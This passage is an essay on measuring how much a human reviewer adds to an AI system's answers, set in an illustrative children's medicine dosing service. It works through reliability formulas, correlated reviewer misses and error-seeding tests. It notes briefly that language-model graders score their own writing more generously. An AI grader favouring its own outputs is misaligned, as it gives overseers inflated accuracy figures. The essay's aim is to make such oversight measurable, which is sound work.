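- Someone sees a stranger running at full speed from the beach and concludes that a tsunami is coming. Whether this belief is reliable depends on what the runner saw and thought, but the runner is not an informant.
- An archaeologist finds an elaborate system of tunnels under an ancient village and concludes that neighbouring tribes sometimes attacked it. Her belief depends on what the villagers believed about their neighbours.
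- A man teaches his grandson how to choose news sources. Sixty years later the grandson believes a report about an environmental disaster, and the reliability of his belief depends partly on his grandfather's old opinions about evidence.

The same problem arises for a supervised pipeline. If anyone whose thinking affects the accuracy of an answer belongs to the process, then the process behind the parent's syrup answer includes the pharmacist, her university lecturers and the editors of the reference book on her desk. Goldberg may have some way of excluding people like the lecturers and editors, but Malmgren could not see what it would be. Any rule for including reviewers needs a clear way to exclude such people.

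Gerken discusses another case, from Frederick Schmitt, that is close to sham review. A doctor tests a patient for strep throat and tells her that she certainly has it. In a second version, the doctor only appears to test her thoroughly and is guessing. Schmitt thinks the patient is equally justified in believing the doctor in both versions. Goldberg disagrees and thinks the only basis for Schmitt's verdict is that the patient cannot tell the difference. Gerken replies that the verdict has another basis, because doctors' statements about medical matters are generally reliable in the patient's society, so believing them is a reliable process even when one doctor cheats.

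Gerken's reply may well be right about the patient's justification, but it would be a poor guide to the quality of the service. Suppose one dose service has a pharmacist who reads every draft, and another has a pharmacist who approves every draft unread. If pharmacists' approvals are generally reliable, patients of both services may be equally justified in believing what they read. But in every 1,000 answers, patients of the first service get 20 wrong ones and patients of the second get 100. Comparing the services therefore requires looking at what the two pharmacists do, whichever side is right about justification. Neither Malmgren nor Gerken denies that other people's thinking affects how often a hearer reaches the truth.

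### Whether machines belong to it too

Even if Goldberg is right about people, his view fits the dose service awkwardly, because the AI system wrote the answer. Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, defends his refusal to extend the process to mere mechanisms such as clocks. According to Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, his reason is that speakers, unlike instruments, can be responsible or irresponsible, rational or irrational. On this view, a pharmacist who spent ten seconds on the draft might belong to the process behind the patient's belief, while the AI system that wrote it would be part of the background.

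Michaelian argues that anyone who counts speakers as part of the process should count machines too. He imagines a man who has been indoors all day and wants to know the temperature outside. In one version, the man asks somebody who has just come in and says it is about 35°C. In the other, the man looks through the window at a thermometer, which reads 35°C. His belief seems to depend on the thermometer's accuracy in just the way it depends on the other person's. Michaelian adds that people assess instruments too, for reliability if not for responsibility.

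Some limit is still necessary, since almost everything carries information about something. Michaelian suggests including only things that process information. A tree's rings carry information about its age but count as background, while an instrument that works out the age from the rings can be part of the process. He mentions other possible criteria, including continuous interaction between the person and the device, and does not choose between them. A language model would easily meet the information-processing criterion but might not meet the interaction criterion when a patient reads a single answer and closes the page.

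Freiman (2023) rejects both of the usual categories for beliefs that people get from conversational AI. Treating the system as an instrument recognizes that the source is not human, but that category was made for reading signs and indicators, not sentences. *Socially Distributed Cognition and the Epistemology of Testimony* offers a way around the question by starting from the whole social system that spreads information. It sets no requirements for the individual speaker or hearer. This seems the more natural starting point for judging a pipeline, where what matters is how the parts work together.

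### When the reviewer has said nothing

Goldberg treats reliance on the absence of a report differently, and does not extend a person's belief-forming process to include the journalists she relies on. A person who is asked whether the prime minister resigned this morning may say no because she would have heard about it. Nobody has told her that the prime minister is still in office, but she is relying on journalists to report a resignation and on friends to mention it. Goldberg sets five conditions for a belief like this to be reliable enough for knowledge: a source covers such matters, it covers them reliably, enough time has passed for a report to appear, no report has appeared, and she would have received one if it had.

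A reviewer who approves drafts before release fits Goldberg's account of testimony better. When the pharmacist approves an answer, she becomes one of the people telling the patient what dose to take, even if she did not choose the words.

A monitor is more like the journalists. Someone who relies on the absence of a correction needs a monitor who is watching, would notice the mistake, has had time to react, and could get a message to them. These are close to Goldberg's conditions, and each can fail separately. If the pharmacist checks answers only after release, the time condition fails until she has checked them. If her corrections go to an inbox the parent never checks, the parent will still be misinformed, however alert the pharmacist is.

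The comparison does not hold when the patient does not know about the monitor. A woman who thinks "I would have heard" is using the silence as a reason, but a patient who has never heard of the pharmacist just believes the answer, as Sonny did in the milk carton case. Such a monitor gives the patient no extra reason to believe the answer, but she still affects how many false beliefs patients are left with, and she belongs in a calculation of the service's reliability if she does so regularly.

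### From the computer to the person using it

Other philosophers have approached the boundary problem by starting with the machine. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in 2018 to address the opacity of computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. As Schmidt and Blatt (2026) describe the account in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, someone is justified in believing a result if the belief comes from a reliable computational process. People don't have to follow the individual steps, but they do have to give reasons for thinking the process reliable, which Goldman's theory does not require.

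Durán and Formanek list four sources for such reasons. The first is verification and validation, which for a dose service would mean testing that the software does what its designers intended and that its answers match the correct doses. The second is robustness analysis, such as checking whether the answer stays the same when a parent words the question differently. The other two are the system's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A pharmacist could supply expert knowledge, but only by vouching for the AI system. Vouching for the system is a different job from stopping its errors, and a pharmacist may vouch for it well without seeing any of its draft answers.

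Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, instead groups the evidence under three headings: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice built into it, and the way various communities test, debate and accept it. He adds in a footnote that the process includes both the algorithm and the wider setting in which people design, use and maintain it. This would make the pharmacist part of the process, but it would also include nearly everyone else connected with the service, which is much the same problem that the grandfather raises for Goldberg's hypothesis. Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán does not work out the consequences of this view.

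Durán is mainly concerned with Paul Humphreys's objection that one outrageous error can be enough to stop us calling an algorithm reliable, however rare such errors are. Durán replies that it depends on what went wrong. An error that recurs when the algorithm is run again under similar conditions is almost certainly systematic, while one that doesn't may have been bad luck. This test is hard to apply to a reviewed service, because a pharmacist who sees the same wrong draft twice may remember it. A colleague could read it instead, but then the process is no longer quite the same.

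He also traces serious errors to evidence of reliability that was missing, mistaken, or good only for other circumstances. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance system reused software that had worked in Ariane 4, and failed when the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for it to store. In terms of the generality problem, engineers had mistaken the record of one type of process for that of another. A service can make the same mistake with a reviewer. A pharmacist's catch rate at 50 drafts a day is weak evidence of what she will catch at 500, even though the software, the pharmacist and the job title are all the same.

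Schmidt and Blatt argue that Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism attributes reliability to the wrong thing. A computer's result leads to a belief only after somebody sees it and decides what to make of it, so that person's thinking is part of the process that produces the belief. Any reliability therefore belongs to the whole process, including the human part, and varies with the person.

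Their example is a robot whose camera software labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that a door is definitely there, while someone who knows the software's weaknesses will be more careful. The same label can therefore be part of a reliable process for the second person but not for the first. They make a similar point about a rescue robot that maps radiation. The map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so a police officer has to know that it may miss other kinds of contamination in a laboratory.

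They keep the narrower measure, which they call computer reliability. This is the system's ability to produce correct results, and engineers already have established ways to measure it. Human-computer reliability is the reliability of the whole process by which a person forms beliefs from those results. It depends heavily on computer reliability but can be higher or lower. They accept that judging the system alone may make sense for a fully automated machine. They also hold that the required rate of true beliefs rises with the moral stakes, and that most people will need certifiers to assess it.

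Their distinction explains why buying a better AI system may not improve the service. If the new system shows "dose, 100%" beside each draft and the pharmacist reads less carefully as a result, computer reliability may go up while her verdicts become less reliable.

Schmidt and Blatt's argument does not quite settle whether the pharmacist belongs to the process behind the patient's belief, however. In the robot example, the person who interprets the result also ends up with the belief. When a pharmacist reviews a dose answer, she forms a belief about the draft, and the patient later forms one about the dose. The argument includes the pharmacist's knowledge in the process behind her own verdict, and the patient's reading in the process behind the patient's belief. Connecting the two processes takes a further step, which could come from Goldberg's hypothesis or from the simpler fact that the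 pharmacist decides what the patient gets to read. The simpler fact is enough for calculating reliability, and it is much harder to dispute.

### A test for including the reviewer

A reviewer belongs to the process if her review regularly covers outputs of the type in question, could change them before anyone relies on them, and is a stable part of how the service produces them. This rule is a synthesis of these writers' arguments. None of them gives a rule for reviewers, and they might not all accept this one.

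Review must regularly reach the outputs because of the generality problem. This requirement ties the reviewer to a type of output described in advance, so a service cannot quote the accuracy of its reviewed answers for answers that nobody reviewed. The reviewer must also be able to change the outputs, which excludes the pharmacist's lecturers and the grandfather, who influenced how somebody would later judge an answer but never saw that answer. This also excludes the runner on the beach. The word "before" matters because of the delay discussed earlier. A correction sent at 9.20 cannot help with a dose that the parent gave at 9.10, though it can help with one due at bedtime.

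The stability criterion comes from Fricker's discussion of outside help. She imagines a gullible person with a guardian angel who steps in whenever someone tells him something false. Fricker treats the angel as part of his surroundings, because without it anyone could fool him. But she allows that an aid that is bound always to be with someone could count as part of the method, as glasses do for a short-sighted person who always wears them. She notes that Goldberg had suggested something similar about small children and their carers. By this standard, a pharmacist on a permanent rota counts as part of the process, but an inspector who reads every draft for one week in March does not, so the service should not quote that week's accuracy in April.

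The test does not measure how good a reviewer is. Under full review, the pharmacist reads all 1,000 drafts, and the service holds each one until she has decided. She does this every day, so she meets all three conditions, and the service's reliability is that of the drafts and her reading together. She is still part of the process when she is tired on Friday afternoons, even if she catches very little, and the service cannot leave her out of its figures for those hours by saying that she was not herself. If the rota makes her tired every Friday, late Friday answers should have a separate figure, but tiredness after a single bad night's sleep is part of the normal variation in her work.

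If the pharmacist reviews a sample of 50 drafts out of 1,000, and the service holds those 50 until she has finished, she belongs to the process behind them but not to the process behind the other 950, which she could not have changed. If the process type is "answers from this service", she is part of it, but for only one answer in twenty. At her usual rate she corrects four of the five or so wrong drafts in the sample, so 96 wrong answers still go out. A service that advertised "pharmacist-reviewed answers" on this basis would be claiming her reliability for 950 answers she had never seen.

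If engineers regularly repair the faults she finds in her sample, she also counts under the test as helping to maintain the AI system. The improvement will show up in the accuracy of later drafts, so adding it as a benefit of review would count it twice.

A reviewer who exists only on paper fails the test, which can happen in several ways. The policy may name a pharmacist who has never opened the queue, so she reviews no outputs at all. Or she may read every draft but have no way to hold one back, so her judgement, however good, cannot change what patients receive. In the most common case, which is perhaps harder to see from outside, the pharmacist opens each draft and clicks "approve" within a second or two without examining it. This fails because the condition requires review, not just approval. If she reads one draft in twenty and approves the rest unread, she is doing sampled review,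 whatever the policy calls it.

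## Calculating what a reviewer adds

Once a pharmacist counts as part of the dose service, her effect on its reliability can be calculated. The rates given here for the service are illustrative.

### When the reviewer can only accept or reject

Suppose the pharmacist may approve a draft or withhold it, but may not rewrite it. Patients whose drafts she withholds get no answer and have to ask elsewhere. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are correct, *s* the share of correct drafts she accepts, and *m* the share of wrong drafts she accepts. Correct answers that go out then make up *a·s* of all drafts, and wrong answers that go out make up (1 − *a*)·*m*. The reliability of the released answers is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

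*a·s* / (*a·s* + (1 − *a*)·*m*)

With *a* = 0.90, *s* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.30, out of every 1,000 drafts she accepts 855 of the 900 correct ones and 30 of the 100 wrong ones. Of the 885 released answers, 96.6 per cent are correct.

The drafts contain nine correct answers for every wrong one. Her review multiplies these odds by *s*/*m*, about 3.2 here, so the released answers contain 28.5 correct ones for every wrong one.

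If *s* equals *m*, the multiplier is one and review adds nothing, however careful the reviewer looks. A pharmacist who approves everything unread has *s* = *m* = 1. Another might study each draft for ten minutes and reject half of them, but choose which half no better than chance. She releases 450 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so the service is still 90 per cent reliable despite her 500 rejections. If she accepts a larger share of the wrong drafts than of the correct ones, she makes the service less reliable.

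A strict reviewer can raise reliability, but she also withholds correct drafts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 drafts are correct, and a pharmacist accepts 60 per cent of the correct drafts and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Reliability rises from 90 per cent to 98.2 per cent among the drafts she accepts, but she withholds 450 drafts, 360 of which were correct.

Filtering cannot create a correct answer. In the first example, patients receive 855 correct answers, compared with 900 if nobody had reviewed the drafts. Another 115 patients receive no answer. Review increases the number of patients who get the right dose only if more than 45 of those 115 find it elsewhere. A service that quotes 96.6 per cent should therefore also report how many questions it left unanswered.

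### When the reviewer can correct drafts

If the pharmacist may rewrite drafts, every patient gets an answer. Let *c* be her catch rate, here the share of wrong drafts that she puts right, and *d* her harm rate. An error that she notices but replaces with a different error does not count towards *c*. The released answers are correct either because she left a correct draft alone or because she fixed a wrong one, so their reliability is:

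*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose a reviewer fixes 70 per cent of wrong drafts and spoils 2 per cent of correct ones. With an AI system that is right 90 per cent of the time, she fixes 70 drafts in every 1,000 and spoils 18, which raises reliability to 95.2 per cent. With a system that is right 99 per cent of the time, she fixes seven and spoils about 20, which lowers reliability to 97.7 per cent. Her rates are the same in both cases, but the second system gives her a tenth as many wrong drafts to fix and slightly more correct ones to spoil.

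Review improves reliability only if she fixes more drafts than she spoils, which means that (1 − *a*)*c* must exceed *a·d*. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

*a* < *c* / (*c* + *d*)

For this pharmacist, the break-even point is 0.70/0.72, or about 97.2 per cent. If the AI system does better than that on its own, her review makes the released answers less reliable.

Even if she fixed every wrong draft from the 99 per cent system, her harm rate of 2 per cent would reduce the service's reliability to just over 98 per cent. At her present catch rate, she would improve reliability only if she spoiled fewer than about seven in every 1,000 correct drafts. A reviewer who changes fewer drafts may therefore do better. If the service let her change a draft only after she had confirmed the new figure in a second source, her catch rate might fall to 50 per cent and her harm rate to 0.2 per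 cent. Reliability would then be 99.3 per cent, slightly better than with no review.

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. But the pharmacist might fix overdoses, while her own errors mostly produce doses that are slightly too low. If each error she fixes is ten times as serious as each one she introduces, the break-even point rises to about 99.7 per cent, and her review of the 99 per cent system becomes worthwhile again. The service would then have good reason to keep her even though she lowers its reliability, because reliability counts all errors equally, however serious they are.

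### When some drafts go out unseen

If she reviews a random share *q* of the drafts and does no harm, the share of answers that go out wrong is (1 − *a*)(1 − *q·c*). With a 20 per cent sample and a catch rate of 70 per cent, 20 of the 100 wrong drafts reach her and she fixes 14. The other 86 go out, so 8.6 per cent of answers are wrong instead of 10 per cent. A pharmacist who caught every error in the same sample would still leave 8 per cent wrong.

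Choosing the right drafts for review makes more difference than raising the reviewer's catch rate. Suppose the AI system's confidence scores are good enough that the lowest-scoring fifth of drafts contains 60 of the 100 wrong ones. At the same catch rate, she fixes 42 of them, and 5.8 per cent of answers are wrong. The calculation is the same as before, except that *q* is now the share of wrong drafts that reach her, not the share of all drafts. It may overestimate her catch rate, because questions that get low confidence scores may well be hard for her too.

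The same substitution works for a monitor who corrects answers after release. If she checks half of the wrong answers before patients act on them and catches 70 per cent of those, patients act on wrong answers 6.5 per cent of the time.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

A pharmacist who fixes 70 per cent of wrong drafts misses 30 per cent. An obvious remedy is to have a colleague read every draft as well. If the colleague also misses 30 per cent, and their misses are independent (a correlation of zero), both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the correlation is 0.5, both will miss 19.5 per cent. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *m* and correlation *r*, the joint rate is *m*² + *r·m*(1 − *m*). A correlation of one means that they miss exactly the same drafts. Of every 30 wrong drafts that get past the first pharmacist, the second stops 21 if their misses are independent,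 but only ten or eleven if the correlation is 0.5.

The filtering example shows the effect of ignoring this. One pharmacist raised reliability from 90 to 96.6 per cent. Suppose a second pharmacist can also withhold drafts, and the two reject correct drafts independently of each other. Reliability then rises to 98.9 per cent if their misses are independent, but to 97.7 per cent if their misses correlate at 0.5. In both cases the number of correct drafts withheld nearly doubles, from 45 to 88.

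The two pharmacists' misses can correlate even if the pharmacists don't know each other. Research on software explains why. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program, then run all the versions and take the majority result, hoping that they will fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the failures need not be independent even when the teams work independently. They defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of all the programs teams might write that would fail on it. The versions fail independently only if every input that can come up is equally difficult.

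They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing tails, and under another a 60 per cent chance. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but they land tails together slightly more often because they share the condition.

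Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that, in general, the chance that two versions both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance can be much larger than the squared average. In their invented example of four possible programs and five inputs, a program picked at random fails 0.58 per cent of the time. Squaring that gives a joint failure rate of about 0.003 per cent, but the true rate is 0.37 per cent, over a hundred times higher.

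Wrong drafts vary in difficulty too. Suppose that 30 of the 100 wrong drafts are hard to spot and 70 are easy, and that each pharmacist misses 24 of the hard ones and six of the easy ones, or 30 per cent overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both pharmacists will miss, on average, about 19 hard drafts (0.8 × 0.8 × 30) and 0.5 easy ones. The total is just under 20, very close to the result for a correlation of 0.5. A draft that the first pharmacist has missed is probably a hard one, so the chance that her colleague will miss it too rises from 30 per cent to about 66 per cent.

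Working conditions can have the same effect as difficult drafts. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, traces joint failures to differences in how likely components are to fail in different environments. Two pharmacists on the same shift share an environment. If each misses 20 per cent of wrong drafts on quiet days and 40 per cent on busy ones, and half the days are busy, both will miss 10 per cent of wrong drafts, instead of the 9 per cent expected if their misses were independent. This increase is small, and a correlation as high as 0.5 would require conditions that differ much more than these quiet and busy days do.

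Versions that rarely fail may still not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which a single version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the spread of difficulty they assumed, it takes seventeen. On the hardest inputs, voting can make an error more likely. If 60 per cent of pharmacists would misjudge a particular draft, a panel of three picked at random has a 65 per cent chance of getting it wrong by majority, and larger panels are wrong more often.

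In a 1986 experiment described by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 separately developed versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed simultaneously far more often than independence would predict. Systems that took a majority vote of three versions were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some trios were considerably worse than some single programs. So if two pharmacists tend to miss the same errors, adding the second will help less than independence would predict, but may still be worthwhile.

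### Choosing a different kind of check

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to versions that come from the same sort of process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that have to use different methods, so that an input may be hard for one team and easy for the other. The covariance between the two sets of difficulties then replaces the variance in the formula. It is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. When inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

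*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists trained students either to read program code for faults or to test what the programs did, then gave them two programs with eight planted faults each. On average, the 27 readers in the analysis missed 42.6 per cent of the faults and the 36 testers missed 48.3 per cent, so reading was the better method when used alone.

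The methods had different weaknesses, however. Readers missed 70.4 per cent of faults in code dealing with train subroutes, while testers missed only 29.2 per cent. On the other faults, readers missed 33.3 per cent and testers 54.6 per cent. From the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two independent readings would leave 24.4 per cent of faults undetected. Squaring the readers' average miss rate would give about 18 per cent. A reading followed by a test would leave 18.9 per cent. Although testing is the weaker method overall, it is a better second check than another reading because it finds more of the faults that the first reading misses.

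These combined figures are calculations, and nobody in the experiment checked a program twice. The advantage also differed between programs. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties was negative in one program and slightly positive in the other, but even there one check of each kind did better than two readings. For the dose service, the equivalent of a test might be a program that recalculates each dose from the child's weight. It would check decimal points consistently, though it would be very poor at judging whether the answer fits the question.

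### Errors that mislead the AI system and the reviewer alike

The AI system and the pharmacist can also have correlated failures. If a parent leaves out the strength of a syrup, neither has enough information. Both may also rely on the same outdated dosing table. Cases like these make shared errors, where the AI system makes a mistake and the pharmacist misses it, more common than they would be if the two failed independently.

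In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes the problem in the same form for software that one party builds and another verifies. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the builder's average flaw rate times the verifier's average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two rates across cases.

The correction formula does not need this extra term if *c* is the pharmacist's catch rate on this AI system's own wrong drafts, because the errors she shares with the system have already lowered that rate. The formula goes wrong when *c* is taken from other work. Suppose she catches 85 per cent of the errors in her colleagues' work, and the service assumes she will do equally well with the AI system. If she catches only 70 per cent of its errors, 3 per cent of released answers will be wrong instead of the expected 1.5 per cent, even before counting any harm she does.

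Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing a verifier's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by the miss rate on flaws from an independent source. Here the ratio would be 30/15, or two, whereas independence would give one. Ghanem's paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment. It argues that a person's independence from a machine depends on both of them and can vary with how they work together, which people who add a human reviewer can easily overlook. For example, a pharmacist who reads the draft before working out the dose herself may adopt its assumptions.

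A second AI system may not be a more independent reviewer than a second person. Ghanem cites a 2026 preprint by Nogueira and colleagues, who compared programs from twelve models and found that the programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote of five gave less than half the improvement it would have given with independent failures.

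Shared difficulty also affects which improvements to an AI system are worth making. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a human reader, who then decides whether to recall the patient. They looked only at missed cancers and used invented figures with realistic orders of magnitude. In their example, 90 per cent of the cancers are easy cases. The software misses 7 per cent of these, and the reader fails to recall 14 per cent of patients when the software has marked the cancer and 18 per cent when it has not. The software misses 41 per cent of the difficult cases, and the reader fails to recall 40 per cent of patients when it has marked the cancer and 90 per cent when it has not.

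Together, the reader and the software miss 18.9 per cent of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases by a factor of ten lowers this only to 18.7 per cent, because the reader does almost as well on those cases without the software. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1 per cent, although only a tenth of cases are difficult. If the software never missed a cancer but the reader did not change, they would still miss 16.6 per cent.

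### When a new model changes the errors

A dose service that replaces its AI system faces a similar problem. Suppose the old model's drafts contain obvious errors 8 per cent of the time, such as an adult dose for a baby, and subtle errors 2 per cent of the time, such as a dose that is wrong only for patients with poor kidney function. The pharmacist corrects 85 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. A better model then cuts the obvious errors to 0.5 per cent but makes just as many subtle ones. Leaving aside any harm she does, the illustrative figures work out as follows:

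| Per 1,000 drafts | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors in the drafts | 80 | 5 |
| Subtle errors in the drafts | 20 | 20 |
| Obvious errors corrected | 68 | 4.25 |
| Subtle errors corrected | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answers released | 30 (3.0%) | 18.75 (1.9%) |
| Catch rate | 70% | 25% |

The pharmacist's catch rate falls from 70 to 25 per cent because most of the errors she was good at catching no longer occur, although she is as good as ever at catching each kind of error. A reviewer's catch rate therefore does not carry over from one model to the next. If the service assumed that she would still catch 70 per cent, it would expect fewer than eight wrong answers per 1,000 instead of about 19.

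The new model makes 75 fewer errors in every 1,000 drafts, but patients receive only about eleven fewer wrong answers, because the pharmacist was already correcting most of those errors. A different upgrade might leave all 80 obvious errors and cut the subtle ones from 20 to two. That would remove only 18 errors from the drafts, but patients would receive about 16 fewer wrong answers, and the pharmacist's catch rate would rise to 83 per cent.

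The change is more serious once her 2 per cent harm rate is included. With a catch rate of 25 per cent, the break-even point drops from 97.2 to 92.6 per cent, which is below the 97.5 per cent reliability of the new model on its own. In every 1,000 drafts she would fix about six and spoil about 20, leaving the service 96.2 per cent reliable. The service was 95.2 per cent reliable with the old model, so the upgrade would look like a success to anyone comparing the two reviewed services. They would have to check the new model's unreviewed drafts to see that she was making them worse.

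A new model will not necessarily remove the obvious errors first. If it cut obvious and subtle errors by the same proportion, the catch rate would stay at 70 per cent. But there is some reason to expect the mix to shift towards subtle errors, since developers can most easily fix the mistakes that people notice. If they train the next model on the pharmacist's corrections, they will be working from errors she already catches. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in programs with several versions, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

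The separate catch rates for obvious and subtle errors are more likely to carry over than the overall rate, because they do not depend on the mix of the two. Strigini and colleagues use this approach to predict results in clinics from results in trials, where difficult cases may be more common. It works only if the cases within each class are about equally hard, and two classes are seldom enough for that. When Littlewood and colleagues sorted the railway faults into two classes, their estimate of what two readings would leave undetected fell from 24.4 to 20.7 per cent, because this ignored the differences among the faults in each class. New subtle errors may likewise be harder to spot than the old ones.

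The class rates can also change if the pharmacist's behaviour changes. Strigini and colleagues warn, for example, that readers might become less attentive as software improves. With the new model in the table, that would make little difference to patients, because the model makes so few obvious errors. If she caught 60 per cent of them instead of 85, about 20 wrong answers would go out in every 1,000 instead of 19.

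## Measuring the supervised system as a whole

The rates in these calculations are illustrative, and a real service has to measure its own. Scoring the answers the service produces in normal use is more reliable than testing the AI system and the pharmacist on separate sets of questions and combining the results with the formulas above. The pharmacist's catch rate depends on which errors the AI system makes, and she may read a draft differently when a machine has written it.

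### The order of the work

The first step is to define the task and what counts as a correct answer. For the dose service, the task might be parents' questions about over-the-counter medicines for children under twelve, and an answer might count as correct only if it gets the dose, the interval and the daily maximum right. These choices can matter as much as the reviewer. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on questions about hospital patients' records. When they required a sound investigation as well as the right verdict, the systems' success rates fell by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points. Anyone who chooses the definition after seeing the answers can pick the one that makes the service look best.

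The review rule comes next, which states who reads which drafts, what the reviewer can see, how long she has and what she may change. It should also name the version of the AI model. The result will apply only to that combination of review rule and model version.

The service then draws a random sample from the questions people actually send, because questions written for testing are likely to be clearer, with fewer missing weights and misspelt medicines. If one parent sends the same question five times, the service should not count the answers as five independent cases. The pharmacist should not know which drafts are in the sample, because she may read those more carefully.

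The fourth step is to establish the right answer to each sampled question from a source independent of the AI system and the reviewer. Two outside pharmacists could work out each dose without seeing the draft or the released answer, and a third could settle their disagreements.

Finally, the service scores the answers it released. It should also score the original drafts, because comparing the two shows the effect of review. At the earlier rates, 1,000 questions would yield 70 wrong drafts that the pharmacist corrected, 30 wrong drafts that she missed and 18 correct drafts that she made wrong. Scoring both versions of one sample therefore gives the whole-system reliability, the catch rate and the harm rate.

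### When the reviewer's own verdict serves as the truth

The fourth step is the most expensive, so a service might be tempted to skip it and treat the pharmacist's verdicts as the right answers because she is the expert.

In the example, the pharmacist changes 88 of the 1,000 drafts. If her verdicts are treated as correct by definition, the AI system was right 91.2 per cent of the time and the released answers are 100 per cent correct. The true figures are 90 and 95.2 per cent. If a pharmacist approved everything unread, this method would put both figures at 100 per cent. The method cannot detect a reviewer's mistakes, because it counts each one as a correct answer.

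Ghanem makes the general point about software that a test suite written by the same process that wrote the program shows only that the program matches that process's assumptions. A weaker form of the problem can return if the outside pharmacists see the approved answer before working out their own, because they may adopt its assumptions. It can also return if the service saves money by having a language model grade the answers, because the grader may give higher scores to text like its own. Panickssery and colleagues, whom Ghanem cites, found that language models recognise their own writing and score it more generously than people do.

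Even a careful outside panel can share a mistake with the service. If the AI system, the reviewer and the panel all use the same outdated dosing table, they will agree on the wrong dose. Ghanem observes that checking an output against a specification cannot show whether the specification is right. Someone therefore has to check the table too, for example against the manufacturer's current guidance.

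### How much a sample can show

If the panel checks 300 released answers and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the service's error rate is below about 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of drawing 300 correct answers would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, and at higher error rates it would be even lower.

When no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of answers checked. The service would need about 3,000 answers without an error to show that its rate is below one in 1,000. A single mistake among 300 answers raises the upper limit from about 1 to about 1.6 per cent. These estimates hold only if the sample is random and the service stays the same.

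Finding no errors in the answers the pharmacist reviewed is little evidence of how well she catches wrong drafts, because the AI system may have drafted all 300 correctly. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the sample will include about 30 wrong drafts, which is enough for a rough estimate of the share she catches. At 99 per cent, it will include about three, which is too few.

It can be hard to tell whether review helps or harms. With the 99 per cent system in the earlier example, the pharmacist lowers reliability by 1.3 percentage points. In a sample of 300, she would fix about two wrong drafts and spoil about six correct ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the service compared each draft with the answer released in its place, it would need to check about 1,300 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm. As AI systems get better, review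 therefore becomes harder to evaluate and less certain to be worth having.

### Planting known errors

Because too few errors occur naturally, the service can introduce some deliberately. It puts mistakes into drafts that it knows to be correct, adds those drafts to the pharmacist's ordinary queue and counts how many of the mistakes she catches. It also makes sure that none of them reaches a patient.

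If she catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, her observed catch rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 67 to 89 per cent. At that range of catch rates, if 100 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong, between 11 and 33 of the wrong drafts get past her. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take around 250 seeded errors. Ghanem recommends including matched drafts without flaws, which would also show how often she changes something that was right.

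But reviewers may catch a larger share of seeded errors than of natural ones, because the mistakes people invent tend to be obvious. A tenfold overdose is easy to write and fairly easy to spot. It is harder to invent a dose that is wrong only for patients with poor kidney function, or wrong for only one of the two syrups a parent might have at home.

The earlier example of a new model shows how large the difference could be. The pharmacist catches only 25 per cent of that model's errors, because most of them are subtle. If the service tested her with only obvious mistakes, it would expect her to catch about 85 per cent. If it used the old model's mix of errors, it would expect 70 per cent.

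Ghanem's ratio of misses on the AI system's own errors to misses on seeded ones would show the difference. Ghanem recommends calculating it separately for each kind of error, but small samples make it very imprecise. If a reviewer misses ten of 50 seeded errors and 15 of 50 of the system's own, the ratio is 1.5, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.75 to 3, so the data are compatible with a ratio of one and no shared errors. Ghanem also advises repeating the measurement whenever the model changes and replacing the test cases periodically, since anyone who learns them can prepare for them.

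The best seeds are probably real wrong drafts that an independent panel has found in the service's past output. The pharmacist's corrections would be a poor source because they include only errors that somebody has already caught.

Seeding may also change the behaviour it measures. A pharmacist who knows that some drafts contain planted mistakes has a reason to stay alert, and Ghanem recommends seeding partly for that reason. The test therefore measures her catch rate in a service that plants errors, and that rate may fall if the service stops planting them.

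### Testing an AI agent and its review rule together

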